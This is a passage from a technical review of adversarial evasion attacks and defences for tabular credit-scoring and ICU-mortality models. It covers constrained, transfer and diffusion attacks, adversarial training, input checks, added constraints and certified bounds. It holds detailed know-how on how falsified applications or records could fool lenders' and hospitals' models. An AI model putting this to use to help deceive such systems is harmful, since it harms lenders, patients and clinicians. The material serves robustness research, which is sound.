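Transfer attacks, in which an attacker prepares altered records against one model and submits them to another, give another test of STG's robustness. If STG's gradients were misleading, records prepared on a model with more useful gradients might fool it better than a direct attack. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran CAA on nine models and tested each set of altered records on the others. The direct attack on STG was stronger than any transferred attack on both datasets. On LCLD, the direct attack left STG at 52.6%, while the best transferred attack, from TabTransformer, left it at 59.8%. On WIDS, the figures were 63.6% and 70.1%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that STG is really robust at a budget of 0.5.

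STG may be robust on LCLD because of the features it uses. It learns during training to ignore features that add little, and on LCLD it may keep mainly those that Lending Club controls, such as the interest rate. An attacker can't change these, so would have little influence over the prediction. Sparsity alone doesn't explain the result, since RLN is also designed to be sparse and its accuracy under attack was 0.0%. Checking which features STG keeps after training would test this explanation.

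If the explanation is right, STG would be less robust against real applicants than these figures suggest. The attack keeps the interest rate fixed, but a lender who believes a false income may offer a lower rate. The false income would then affect the prediction of a model that relies heavily on the rate.

### Decision trees

Lenders commonly use tree ensembles, and XGBoost had the best AUC on both tasks. CAPGD can't attack trees because they have no gradients, so CAA relies on MOEVA alone. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues ran MOEVA on an LCLD random forest with a budget of 0.2. It succeeded for 41.5% of the loans, less than half its success rate on the neural network. The rate rises to 61.8% if rows that violate the constraints also count. An older attack designed for decision trees fooled the forest for 11.9% of the loans, but never with a row that satisfied the constraints.

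Djilani and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.5 and added XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The table shows each model's accuracy under their direct attack and under the most effective set of adversarial records transferred from another model.

| Model | LCLD, no attack | LCLD, direct | LCLD, best transfer | WIDS, no attack | WIDS, direct | WIDS, best transfer |
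|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 | 49.3 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 80.4 | 35.7 | 56.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 70.7 | 30.8 | 46.2 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 75.5 | 30.5 | 56.4 |

Records prepared against VIME, without any access to the random forest, reduced the forest's robust accuracy on LCLD to 6.5%. Under direct attack it was 27.5%, which compares well with most of the neural networks, so the direct attack had missed many valid adversarial examples. A forest's score stays constant between the points where its trees split, so a genetic search gets no sense of direction from most small changes. VIME's score changes smoothly, and CAPGD can follow its gradient to rows that happen to fool the forest too.

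XGBoost also did badly on LCLD, where the records from VIME left it at 10.2%, almost the same result as the direct attack. Keeping the model secret would therefore have given a lender little protection from somebody who could train a similar network. This attacker would still need a lot, including the same features, the constraints and comparable training data. VIME and XGBoost learned from the same loans. An outsider could get equivalent data for a lender with public records, but rarely for a private bank.

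On WIDS, XGBoost's robust accuracy was 35.7%, lower than that of four of the five neural networks, even though CAA used only MOEVA against it. XGBoost also classified more of the unaltered deaths correctly than any other model, so higher accuracy didn't bring higher robustness. Transferred attacks were less effective than on LCLD. The most effective set left XGBoost at 56.7%, which suggests that a hospital model is harder to attack without direct access than a credit model, at least at this budget.

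The random forest missed about half of the deaths even before any attack (its clean accuracy was 49.3%). A lower cut-off for predicting death would catch more deaths and might also change the model's robust accuracy, so its rank on WIDS is weak evidence about random forests in general.

The 2025 study's CAA figures for the five neural networks are within 2.3 percentage points of the earlier results in the main table on both tasks. The results for CAPGD run on its own were less consistent, with TabTransformer on LCLD left at 36.9%, compared with 27.1% in the earlier results.

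### Tabular foundation models

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are tabular foundation models, which learn general patterns from many artificial tables before they are used on any real task. A lender gives the model labelled examples, called the context, together with the new application, and the model predicts the outcome without being trained on loans. Djilani and colleagues gave the models up to 10,000 examples, about 1% of the LCLD training loans. Their AUC of 0.71 on LCLD and 0.88 on WIDS was still close to that of the fully trained models.

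The two foundation models are not especially robust. On LCLD, the CAA attack reduced the robust accuracy of both to about 10%, which is higher than four of the five neural networks but far below the fifth, STG. On WIDS, their robust accuracy was about 31%, lower than every neural network except TabNet. A full attack on a foundation model took about an hour on one graphics processor, and the MOEVA attack within CAA accounted for more than 90% of the computation. Doubling MOEVA's generations to 200 reduced robust accuracy further on WIDS but left it about the same on LCLD.

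An attacker may not know the model's context, so Djilani and colleagues altered records to attack a copy of the model with a different context, then submitted those records to the original.

| What the attacker knows | LCLD, TabPFNv2 | LCLD, TabICL | WIDS, TabPFNv2 | WIDS, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the context | 46.0 | 43.4 | 36.9 | 50.4 |
| 10,000 other records from the same training data | 32.6 | 27.9 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
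| The exact context | 9.2 | 10.1 | 30.8 | 30.5 |

On LCLD, keeping the context secret made attacks much less successful, but an attacker with other loans from the same source could still overturn about half of the correct decisions. For TabPFNv2 on WIDS, an attacker with a tenth of the context did nearly as well as one with all of it. The LCLD figures vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points for TabICL in the first row.

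A larger context didn't reliably help either. When Djilani and colleagues increased it from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, TabPFNv2 became much less robust on LCLD, while TabICL hardly changed. They suggest that a small sample from such a large dataset may cause overfitting, but they didn't test this.

### Black-box tools and generative attacks

Most attackers can see only a model's outputs. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia et al., 2026) presents AURORA, an open-source tool that runs five attacks, four of which need only the model's predicted classes or scores. The constrained versions of these attacks round whole-number features and leave exactly one category active. This rules out a loan whose purpose is 0.6 "car" and 0.4 "medical", but it doesn't enforce relations between features, so a $9,000 loan could still have the instalment of a $10,000 loan.

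AURORA also gives partial credit to unrealistic attacks, whereas the Luxembourg tests count an invalid record as a failure. AURORA sets a threshold distance based on the number of categorical features and the median values of the numerical ones. A successful attack within the threshold counts in full, one at 1.5 times the threshold counts as 0.55 of a success, and one at twice the threshold counts as 0.1. Invalid categories add to the measured distance. The resulting score is smoother but harder to interpret, since ten unrealistic records can count as much as one realistic record. Silva and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a tree-based detector of network intrusions, so their results are not direct evidence about credit-scoring or ICU mortality models.

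Generative models offer a different way to keep altered records realistic. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from real records. Given a distorted row, it moves the row step by step towards the kind of row it saw in training. Their attack, CARDIFF, alternates between two stages:

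1. Take several PGD steps to raise the model's error.
2. Take several denoising steps, and after each one move the row a little further in the direction that reduces the constraint violation fastest.

Stoian and colleagues found that generators tend to break exact rules, which is why the correction after each denoising step is necessary. Dogoulis and colleagues measure a row's violation as the sum of the squared amounts by which it breaks each of six LCLD relations.

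| Attack on LCLD | Robust accuracy | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF came much closer to satisfying the rules than the other attacks and fooled the model more often than PGD or CPGD. However, its average violation is still above zero, so at least some of its records describe impossible loans. The robust accuracies also can't be compared with those for CAA, because they appear to count impossible loans as successful attacks. PGD produced no valid LCLD records in the 2021 tests, so if invalid records counted as failures here, it should have left the model's accuracy almost unchanged, but the model's accuracy under PGD was 46.6%.

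CAPGD's violation of 157.8 is surprising for an attack that repairs the row after every step. A few rows with very large violations may explain part of it, since squaring lets them dominate the average, or the repair may not have covered the six relations in this test. A count of the rows that break no rule would be easier to interpret.

CARDIFF may still help an attack avoid combinations of values that break no stated rule but that no lender would ever see, because its diffusion model learns from real loans. Whether it does this is unknown, since Dogoulis and colleagues didn't ask lending experts to judge the altered records. The method also needs constraints that change smoothly. It can reduce the error in an instalment a little at a time, but if a loan must last either 36 or 60 months, it has no gradual path from one permitted term to the other.

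## Defence experiments: adversarial training, added data and input checks

Adversarial training is the most common defence against evasion attacks. During training, the developer attacks the model and adds the altered records, with their original labels, to what it learns from. On LCLD, this raised TabTransformer's accuracy under CAA, the combined gradient and search attack, from 7.9% to 70.3%. TabNet, trained the same way, recognised no defaults.

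### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights *θ* that make the model's average error on real records small. Adversarial training instead tries to make the error small on the worst record an attacker could reach from each real one:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>*δ* ∈ Δ(*x*)</sub> *ℓ*(*h<sub>θ</sub>*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

E is the average over the training data, *ℓ* is the error, and Δ(*x*) is the set of changes that stay within the budget and satisfy the domain constraints. Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance of default for a loan that did default. With the usual logarithmic error, the error is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If some valid change to the row lowers the prediction to 30%, the error rises to 1.20, and adversarial training tries to reduce this larger error.

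Finding the true maximum is usually too hard, so developers approximate it with an attack. For a constrained table, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Take a batch of real records and, if using added data, an equal number of synthetic ones.
2. Attack half of them on the current version of the model, within the budget and the constraints.
3. Give each altered record the label of its original.
4. Update the weights using both altered and unaltered records.
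5. Repeat with a new batch and new attacks, because the updated model has different weaknesses.

Step 3 assumes that the change doesn't affect the true outcome, which is doubtful for clinical readings. For example, the attack might raise the low blood pressure readings of patients who died. If the model trains on too many of these altered records, it could learn to give blood pressure too little weight.

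### Results on real records

For TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues trained the five neural networks with and without adversarial training, and with and without six kinds of added data. Their detailed results cover 270 models on four datasets. The table shows the effect of adversarial training on LCLD and WIDS without added data. Clean and robust accuracy are percentages of the critical class, so they exclude false alarms. The last two columns give the adversarially trained model's results on all unaltered test records.

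| Data and model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after | AUC, after | Precision, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 73.9 | 7.9 | 70.3 | 0.711 | 0.293 |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 0.716 | 0.309 |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0 | 65.5 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 0.713 | 0.321 |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4 | 15.6 | 53.6 | 12.1 | 0.679 | 0.432 |
| LCLD, TabNet | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.656 | – |
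| WIDS, TabTransformer | 75.5 | 77.3 | 45.9 | 65.1 | 0.869 | 0.272 |
| WIDS, RLN | 77.5 | 78.0 | 60.9 | 66.6 | 0.867 | 0.268 |
| WIDS, VIME | 72.3 | 72.1 | 50.3 | 52.1 | 0.858 | 0.291 |
| WIDS, STG | 77.6 | 62.6 | 63.8 | 45.2 | 0.865 | 0.381 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 98.4 | 5.3 | 58.4 | 0.835 | 0.090 |

Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN much more robust on LCLD. CAA reversed about 89% of TabTransformer's correct predictions of default before the training and about 5% after it. TabTransformer's AUC fell by only 0.006, but the model also flagged more loans. It wrongly flagged about 109,000 loans that borrowers repaid, up from about 93,000. This greater tendency to flag loans explains some of the rise in robust accuracy, but at most a small part of the 62-point gain.

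The WIDS gains are smaller, partly because most of those networks were fairly robust to begin with. RLN gained less than six points.

TabularBench's summary table gives the undefended STG model a robust accuracy of 50.3% on WIDS, which needs correcting. The benchmark's own detailed results give 63.8%, the same as the earlier attack paper, and Djilani and colleagues got 63.6% when they later attacked the model again. The 50.3% is identical to VIME's figure in the same row, so it is probably a copying mistake. It makes adversarial training look almost harmless for STG on WIDS, with a drop of 5 points in robust accuracy instead of almost 19.

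### Why some models collapsed

After adversarial training on LCLD, STG caught 17% of defaults, down from 66%. Its overall accuracy still rose from 64.6% to 78.8%, because most borrowers repay. TabNet's rose to 79.9%, because it never predicted default.

However, TabNet's AUC was 0.656, so it could still rank borrowers by risk to some extent. It caught nobody because all its scores were on the same side of the cut-off. Two other TabNets had the same problem after adversarial training with synthetic loans, one using loans from the generator WGAN and the other using loans from GOGGLE. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.688 and 0.683, but the WGAN model flagged no loans and the GOGGLE model flagged all of them.

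On WIDS, adversarial training pushed TabNet towards flagging everybody. Its clean accuracy of 98.4% looks excellent until one sees the precision of 0.090, which is simply the death rate in the test data. Of every 1,000 patients, it flags about 984, including 89 of the 90 who die and about 895 who survive. (One of the benchmark's tables gives its recall as 0.750. That can't be right, because its overall accuracy is 10.4%. With a recall of 0.750 and a precision of 0.090, overall accuracy would be about 30%.)

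A developer could probably recover some of these models' usefulness by moving the cut-off after training, for instance so that the model flags as many loans as before. The benchmark doesn't report robust accuracy at an adjusted cut-off, so it's unclear whether the adjusted model would be robust.

Simonetto and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse in the synthetic data. They compared LCLD loans from WGAN, which had led to the collapse, with loans from two generators they considered healthy. Statistical tests showed no pattern specific to WGAN, and a detector couldn't distinguish its loans from those of TableGAN, one of the healthy generators. They concluded that no evident property of the generated loans explains the collapse.

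The detailed results suggest that the cause has more to do with TabNet. Of the benchmark's 14 TabNets for LCLD, all but the one with ordinary training on real loans only have a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.031 or less, where 0 is no better than guessing. None of the other four architectures failed this completely on LCLD with any generator. One possible explanation is batch normalisation, which rescales values in TabNet using averages from its training batches. If many training records are synthetic or attacked, those averages may not suit a test set of real loans, which could shift all the scores at once. The researchers didn't test this.

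A few collapses on WIDS were worse. VIME trained with synthetic patients from the CTGAN generator had an AUC of 0.482, and RLN trained adversarially with CTGAN data had 0.425. These models rank patients slightly worse than chance, so no cut-off would make them useful. Their robust accuracy is 100% because they flag every patient.

The published standard deviations don't measure how often a collapse would happen again if the models were retrained. The benchmark averages its attack results over five random seeds, but every model's clean accuracy has a standard deviation of zero, which means the five runs repeated the attack on a single trained copy of each model. STG's bad result on LCLD could therefore come from one unlucky training run. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for TabNet, which failed in many settings.

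### Adding synthetic records

The benchmark creates added data with six methods, five of which are trained generators. WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN each train a generator against a second network that is trained to recognise fake records. TVAE compresses records into a short code and learns to rebuild them, and GOGGLE learns a graph of which features depend on which. Each of the five generators produced 100 times as many records as the original dataset. The sixth method, Cutmix, combines two real rows of the same class, taking a random half of the features from one and the rest from the other.

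Cutmix easily creates records of impossible loans. If one borrower took $10,000 and another took $25,000, the mixed row may have the first loan's amount and the second loan's instalment. The benchmark's collection includes synthetic data that satisfies the constraints and synthetic data that doesn't, but the paper doesn't specify which kind the researchers used to train the models. Some of the useful training records may therefore describe impossible loans.

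Extra data without adversarial training did little to improve robustness on LCLD. RLN's robust accuracy stayed at or below 0.5% with every kind of added data, and TabTransformer's stayed between 4.8% and 10.1%. Combining extra data with adversarial training worked much better, especially for the models that adversarial training alone had helped little or made worse. The table includes the share of all test loans that each model flags, calculated from its recall and precision and the 20.1% default rate.

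| LCLD model and training | AUC | Loans flagged | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, ordinary | 0.717 | 45% | 69.5 | 7.9 |
| TabTransformer, adversarial | 0.711 | 51% | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| TabTransformer, adversarial with CTGAN | 0.694 | 60% | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| TabTransformer, adversarial with TVAE | 0.702 | 46% | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| STG, ordinary | 0.709 | 42% | 66.4 | 53.6 |
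| STG, adversarial | 0.679 | 8% | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| STG, adversarial with CTGAN | 0.700 | 63% | 82.0 | 81.2 |
| STG, adversarial with TVAE | 0.706 | 45% | 68.9 | 67.8 |
| VIME, adversarial | 0.713 | 41% | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| VIME, adversarial with TVAE | 0.705 | 45% | 67.8 | 66.1 |
| RLN, adversarial | 0.716 | 45% | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| RLN, adversarial with TVAE | 0.708 | 44% | 67.0 | 64.3 |

Leaving aside the TabNet that flags everything, STG with CTGAN has the highest robust accuracy on LCLD, at 81.2%. But a lender that used it would turn down 63% of the loans, all of which Lending Club had approved. The TVAE versions are more useful to compare because all four flag between 44% and 46% of the loans. Their robust accuracies range only from 64.3% to 67.8%, while those of the undefended networks ranged from 0.0% to 53.6%. On this evidence, the choice of architecture matters much less once the training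 works.

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that CTGAN is the best source of added data for performance without an attack. That holds for their accuracy measure, which counts only the critical class. But with ordinary training on LCLD, CTGAN mostly made the models flag more loans. It lowered the AUC of all five architectures and the precision of the four that didn't collapse.

They also recommend Cutmix for robustness because it was the best method in 7 of their 20 combinations of dataset and architecture. However, it is a poor choice for WIDS at the benchmark's cut-offs. Combining it with adversarial training left all five architectures less robust than adversarial training alone, and RLN fell from 66.6% to 59.9%. TVAE data raised RLN to 71.1%, but the model then flagged about 29% of patients, compared with 25% for the undefended RLN. A hospital would have to decide whether its staff could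 handle the extra alarms.

### Do accurate models become robust ones?

With ordinary training, clean accuracy barely predicts robustness. The correlation between the two was 0.15 across the LCLD models and 0.03 across the WIDS models. With adversarial training, it rose to 0.76 and 0.79.

The higher correlation between clean and robust accuracy after adversarial training probably largely reflects how many people each model flags. Both figures measure recall on the critical class, so a model that flags more records tends to score higher on both. With ordinary training, the attack breaks most LCLD models whatever their clean accuracy, which hides this connection. After successful adversarial training, robust accuracy is often only a few points below clean accuracy, so the two rise together. The correlation is therefore not enough to justify choosing an adversarially trained model by its clean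 accuracy alone. A correlation between AUC and robust accuracy, measured with every model flagging the same share of records, would be much more informative.

### Tests that ignore the constraints

TabularBench counts impossible records as failed attacks, so testing a model with an attack that ignores the domain constraints overestimates its robustness. The same test would underestimate robustness if those records counted as successes.

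On LCLD, the unconstrained attack had almost no effect. It left RLN at its clean accuracy of 68.3%, while the constrained attack reduced it to 0.0%. A lender who tested only with the unconstrained attack would see no reason to use adversarial training, and would choose TabTransformer over STG for its higher accuracy (69.5% against 66.4%). Under the constrained attack, however, STG was much more robust than TabTransformer.

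WIDS has simpler rules, so the unconstrained attack is a somewhat better guide there to robustness under the constrained attack. The correlation between robust accuracy under the two attacks was 0.62 across models with ordinary training and 0.91 across those with adversarial training. Results from the unconstrained attack can still be very misleading for a single model. Undefended TabNet had a robust accuracy of 73.1% under the unconstrained attack but only 5.3% under the constrained one.

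Simonetto and colleagues also attacked the best adversarially trained models with larger budgets and longer searches. On the phishing data, TabNet with added data kept more than 40% robust accuracy at a distance of 5, ten times the usual budget, while TabNet with adversarial training alone fell to 0%. They plot the LCLD and WIDS results but don't give the numbers. The phishing result is a reason to be careful with the 70.3% for TabTransformer on LCLD, because a model that is robust at one distance can fail completely at another.

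### Fixed adversarial examples are a weaker defence

For the 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues used a simpler method, much like the one the group had used on the bank's forest. They generated adversarial examples once, added them to the training data and retrained the model. To compare their two attacks fairly, they used the same original loans for both.

| Retraining of the LCLD network | CPGD success | MOEVA success |
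|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| On CPGD examples | 8.78% | 94.90% |
| On MOEVA examples | 2.70% | 85.20% |

Training on examples from the weak gradient attack gave almost no protection against MOEVA, the strong search attack. Training on MOEVA examples helped against both attacks, but MOEVA still succeeded for most loans. Using about three times as many MOEVA examples, some 94,000, reduced its success rate only to 82%.

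TabTransformer and RLN did far better in TabularBench, probably in part because their training used new attacks as the weights changed. The 2021 network trained on a fixed set of examples, which it could learn to resist while staying weak elsewhere. The researchers had also limited the training attack to a distance of 0.05 but allowed the test attack up to 0.2. Since the networks and the attacks differ too, the two studies can't show how much each difference contributed.

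Retraining slowed the attack. MOEVA reached an 84% success rate after 12 generations against the original network, but needed about 100 against the retrained one. The slowdown could help if a lender limits queries, although 100 generations is still a short run for an attacker who has a copy of the model.

### Rejecting invalid records

A lender or hospital can also check each record against the domain constraints before the model scores it. TabularBench assumes such a check, with the system quarantining any record that violates a constraint and treating it as a refusal. All the robust accuracies in the benchmark therefore depend on the operator enforcing every listed constraint, and a system without the checks could do worse.

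How much the input check helps depends on whether the attacker knows the domain rules. In the 2021 tests, rejecting invalid rows would have stopped every ordinary PGD attack that fooled the network. It would have lowered MOEVA's success rate only from 99.9% to 97.48%, because MOEVA takes the rules into account.

Simonetto and colleagues report that every record in the benchmark's datasets satisfies the constraints, so the check would reject no real records there. Live data will be less tidy. For example, a nurse may enter a day's lowest and highest readings in the wrong fields. The check is useful for catching such mistakes even if nobody is attacking the system, but the hospital must still assess the patient. Treating the invalid record as the critical class, as the benchmark does, would automatically trigger a mortality warning. It would be more sensible to ask staff to repeat or confirm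 the measurement.

### Adding constraints on purpose

If constraints make attacks harder, a developer might invent more of them. Simonetto and colleagues tried this by adding features that depend on pairs of existing ones. For features *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> with training averages *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, the new feature is

*f<sub>e</sub>*(*x*) = (*x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *m*<sub>1</sub>) XOR (*x*<sub>2</sub> ≥ *m*<sub>2</sub>)

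XOR means "one or the other but not both", so the feature *f<sub>e</sub>* is 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. The new constraint requires *f<sub>e</sub>* to match this definition.

Suppose the average income is $75,000 and the average loan is $15,000. A borrower who earns $48,000 and asks for $10,000 is below both, so *f<sub>e</sub>* is 0. If an attack raises the income to $80,000, *f<sub>e</sub>* has to become 1 or the row is invalid. Since *f<sub>e</sub>* is also an input to the model, changing it may move the score in a direction the attacker doesn't want. XOR also has no useful gradient, so a gradient attack can't take this change into account.

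The researchers built these features from pairs of the most important mutable features, keeping the number of pairs below a quarter of the number of original features. For LCLD, which has 47 features, this limit allows five mutable features and therefore ten pairs.

| Defence on LCLD | MOEVA success, neural network | MOEVA success, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.48% | 41.51% |
| Added constraints | 80.43% | 19.73% |
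| Retraining on MOEVA examples | 82.00% | 3.90% |
| Both | about 77% | 0.77% |

The added constraints also reduced CPGD's success rate on the neural network from 9.85% to zero, and the researchers report that the models performed about as well as before on unaltered records.

I would expect an actual applicant to find this less of an obstacle.

The lender's software would calculate *f<sub>e</sub>* from the form, so every application would satisfy the new constraint automatically. The later attack CAPGD also recalculates features defined by a rule, which would probably remove some of the difficulty of satisfying the constraint. The defence may still help if the new features make the model harder to fool, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the added constraint.

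The forest's 0.77% also needs a tougher test, because the 2021 study did not include transferred attacks, which use records prepared against a different model. Djilani and colleagues found that an undefended LCLD forest misclassified records prepared against VIME much more often than records from a direct attack, so MOEVA misses many of a forest's weaknesses.

### Recalculating features that depend on other records

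CAPGD's repair step can recalculate an instalment because all the inputs to the calculation are in the same row. Many lenders and payment companies also use features that summarise other records, such as the number of transactions on a card in the last 24 hours. If an attack changes this count from 5 to 12, the new value may imply a transaction history that nobody could produce.

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, attacks only the raw transaction and then updates the features that depend on it. If a card's total for the last hour is 1,200 and the attack cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the new total is exactly 1,150. Updating the features is harder when the attack changes the time of a payment, because different payments then fall within the hour. Recalculating the features for every attempted attack would be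 slow, so the researchers estimate them. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large shop, they look up the average value at the new time. For quieter groups, such as payments on a single card, they train a separate model to predict the effect of a delay.

The classifier consists of boosted decision trees, like the XGBoost models that TabularBench leaves undefended. In each round, the researchers attack a sample of fraudulent payments, update the trees using the altered payments, and then attack a validation set. They stop when performance on that set stabilises. The method prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under very aggressive attacks, the undefended model did no better than guessing.

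These results come from card fraud, but the approach would suit a lender whose model uses past transactions, and perhaps a hospital that calculates severity scores from several readings. It requires the raw records and the code that creates the features, which outside researchers rarely have.

### Changing a foundation model's examples

A tabular foundation model offers two things to train: its weights and its context, the labelled examples it consults when it makes a prediction. Djilani and colleagues tried both. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the weights in the usual way. Their alternative, adversarial in-context learning, leaves the weights alone and looks for changes *δ*\* to the context that reduce the worst-case error:

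min<sub>*δ*\*</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>*δ*</sub> *ℓ*(*h*(*x* + *δ* | *X*<sub>context</sub> + *δ*\*, *Y*<sub>context</sub>), *y*) ]

In practice, they approximate this as follows:

1. Split the context into several parts.
2. Treat one part as new applications and use the others as the context.
3. Attack the chosen part.
4. Put the altered records into the context in place of the originals, with the original labels.
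5. Do the same for the other parts, then split the context again and repeat.

Each attack starts from the clean version of a record, so changes can't accumulate over repeated rounds. The model then receives examples of altered loans with their true outcomes whenever it scores a new application.

On LCLD, this defence raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, while fine-tuning the weights helped much less. The perturbation budget was 0.3 in training and 0.5 in testing, so the attacker could change inputs more than any example in the context had been changed.

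They compare this with 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG. That figure is close to the 81.2% for STG with CTGAN data and far from the 12.1% for STG with adversarial training alone, so the comparison is probably with the model trained on CTGAN data, which flags 63% of all loans. The gap between the two approaches may be smaller when the models flag equal numbers of borrowers.

### Certified bounds

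A certified bound proves that no change within stated limits can move a score across the cut-off. The best-corner calculation for monotone models is one example. Adversarial training gives no such proof, because a better attack may find an adversarial example that CAA missed. TabularBench includes no certified defences, so it has no comparable figures for LCLD or WIDS.

A simple bound also exists for tree ensembles that aren't monotone. Let the score be the sum of the outputs of *K* trees, and let *B* be the box of rows that the attacker can reach. For each tree, find the lowest output among the leaves that some row in *B* can reach, then add up these minimums. Every tree's output is at least its own minimum, so for every row *x′* in *B*

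*s*(*x′*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *T<sub>k</sub>*(*x′*) ≥ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> min<sub>*z* ∈ *B*</sub> *T<sub>k</sub>*(*z*)

If the sum on the right is at or above the lender's cut-off, no attack in the box can turn the refusal into an approval.

The bound can be too low because different trees may reach their minimums at different rows. Suppose an applicant earns $48,000 and could state anything from $43,000 to $53,000. The first tree gives 0.2 if income is at least $50,000 and 0.6 otherwise. The second gives 0.1 if income is below $45,000 and 0.5 otherwise. Her score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the bound is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. But no income is both at least $50,000 and below $45,000, so the lowest score she can reach is 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.6, her refusal is robust, but the bound is too low to prove it.

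If every tree is monotone in the same direction for each adjustable feature, all the trees reach their minimums at the same corner of the box, so the bound is exact for that box. As with the best-corner method, ignoring the relations between features can make the bound too cautious but can't produce a false certificate. The lender still has to set the box's limits correctly, because the proof doesn't cover an applicant who overstates her income by more than the box allows.

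## How large and how costly a realistic change is

Certified bounds, attacks and adversarial training all need a limit on how far a record may change. Most of the LCLD and WIDS experiments use an L2 distance of 0.5. A valid example within that distance may still be a record that no applicant would bother to produce. Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because it is well established. They acknowledge that other measures exist for tabular data, and that researchers hadn't compared these with one another or checked them against human judgement.

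### What a distance of 0.5 allows

The L2 distance squares the change in each feature, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

‖*δ*‖<sub>2</sub> = √(*δ*<sub>1</sub>² + *δ*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *δ<sub>d</sub>*²)

If the distance uses the 0-to-1 scale of the group's framework, an attacker can move one feature by up to half its range in the training data, four features by a quarter of their ranges each (4 × 0.25² = 0.5²), or 25 features by a tenth each.

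The ranges in the table are round figures for illustration, not the limits in the datasets.

| Feature | Assumed range | One feature changed | Four changed | 25 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $0 to $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Loan amount | $1,000 to $40,000 | $19,500 | $9,750 | $3,900 |
| Day's lowest systolic pressure | 40 to 160 mmHg | 60 mmHg | 30 mmHg | 12 mmHg |
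| Day's lowest temperature | 32 to 38°C | 3°C | 1.5°C | 0.6°C |

On these figures, an applicant who earns $48,000 could claim $548,000. A more ordinary lie, from $48,000 to $53,000, uses 1% of the budget. The largest allowable lie depends on the highest income in the training data. If one borrower had reported $10 million, the same budget would allow a lie of $5 million, unless the researchers compress incomes before scaling them (with a logarithm, for instance).

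The intensive-care budget is just as loose. For the patient whose systolic pressure ranged from 68 to 118 on his first day, it allows an attacker to raise the lowest value to 118, a distance of 50/120, or 0.42. The altered record still meets the constraint that the lowest value can't exceed the highest, but it shows the same systolic pressure all day.

Categorical features have the opposite problem. Switching a loan's purpose from "car" to "medical" changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the distance treats these columns like any others, a budget of 0.5 rules out every change of category, as well as a switch between a 36-month and a 60-month term, which is a distance of at least 1. The main LCLD results would then cover only changes to numerical features. This is worth checking in the code before reusing the results, because measuring category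 changes differently would alter which attacks are possible.

Silva and colleagues count a change of category as 2 in their tool AURORA, because two columns change. They set the largest distance that escapes a penalty at

threshold = 2*C* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |median(*X<sub>j</sub>*)|

where *C* is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numerical ones. Changing every category in the record adds up to exactly 2*C*, so an attack could do that and still count as fully realistic. On the same application, the L2 budget may forbid any change of category while AURORA's threshold permits all of them at once.

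### Other measures of size

The table lists four alternatives, with *x* as the original record and *x′* as the altered one.

| Measure | Formula | A change is large when |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted distance | ‖(*x′* − *x*) ⊙ *v*‖<sub>*p*</sub>² | it affects features that predict the outcome |
| Deviation | √((*x′* − *x*) *V*<sup>−1</sup> (*x′* − *x*)<sup>T</sup>) | features move against their usual pattern |
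| Sparsity | number of features where *x′<sub>i</sub>* ≠ *x<sub>i</sub>* | it affects many features |
| Sensitivity | Σ<sub>*i*</sub> \|*x′<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*\| / *s<sub>i</sub>* | it affects features that normally vary little |

LowProFool, an attack by Ballet and colleagues, uses the weighted distance, in which ⊙ multiplies each feature's change by its own weight from *v*. Each weight is the absolute value of the feature's correlation with the outcome. The weighting is based on the assumption that people look hardest at the features that matter, so an attack should change the others. This works poorly in intensive care. Very high and very low heart rates are both dangerous, so the correlation between heart rate and death may be close to zero. LowProFool would then give heart rate a low weight, as if clinicians did not monitor it.

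Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, where *V* records how the features vary together. Suppose a patient's lowest systolic pressure and lowest mean pressure have a correlation of 0.9. One attack raises both by one standard deviation. Another raises the first by one standard deviation and lowers the second by the same amount. Measured in standard deviations, the two attacks are the same straight-line distance from the original. But for two features with changes *a* and *b* and correlation *ρ*, the squared deviation is

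(*a*² + *b*² − 2*ρab*) / (1 − *ρ*²)

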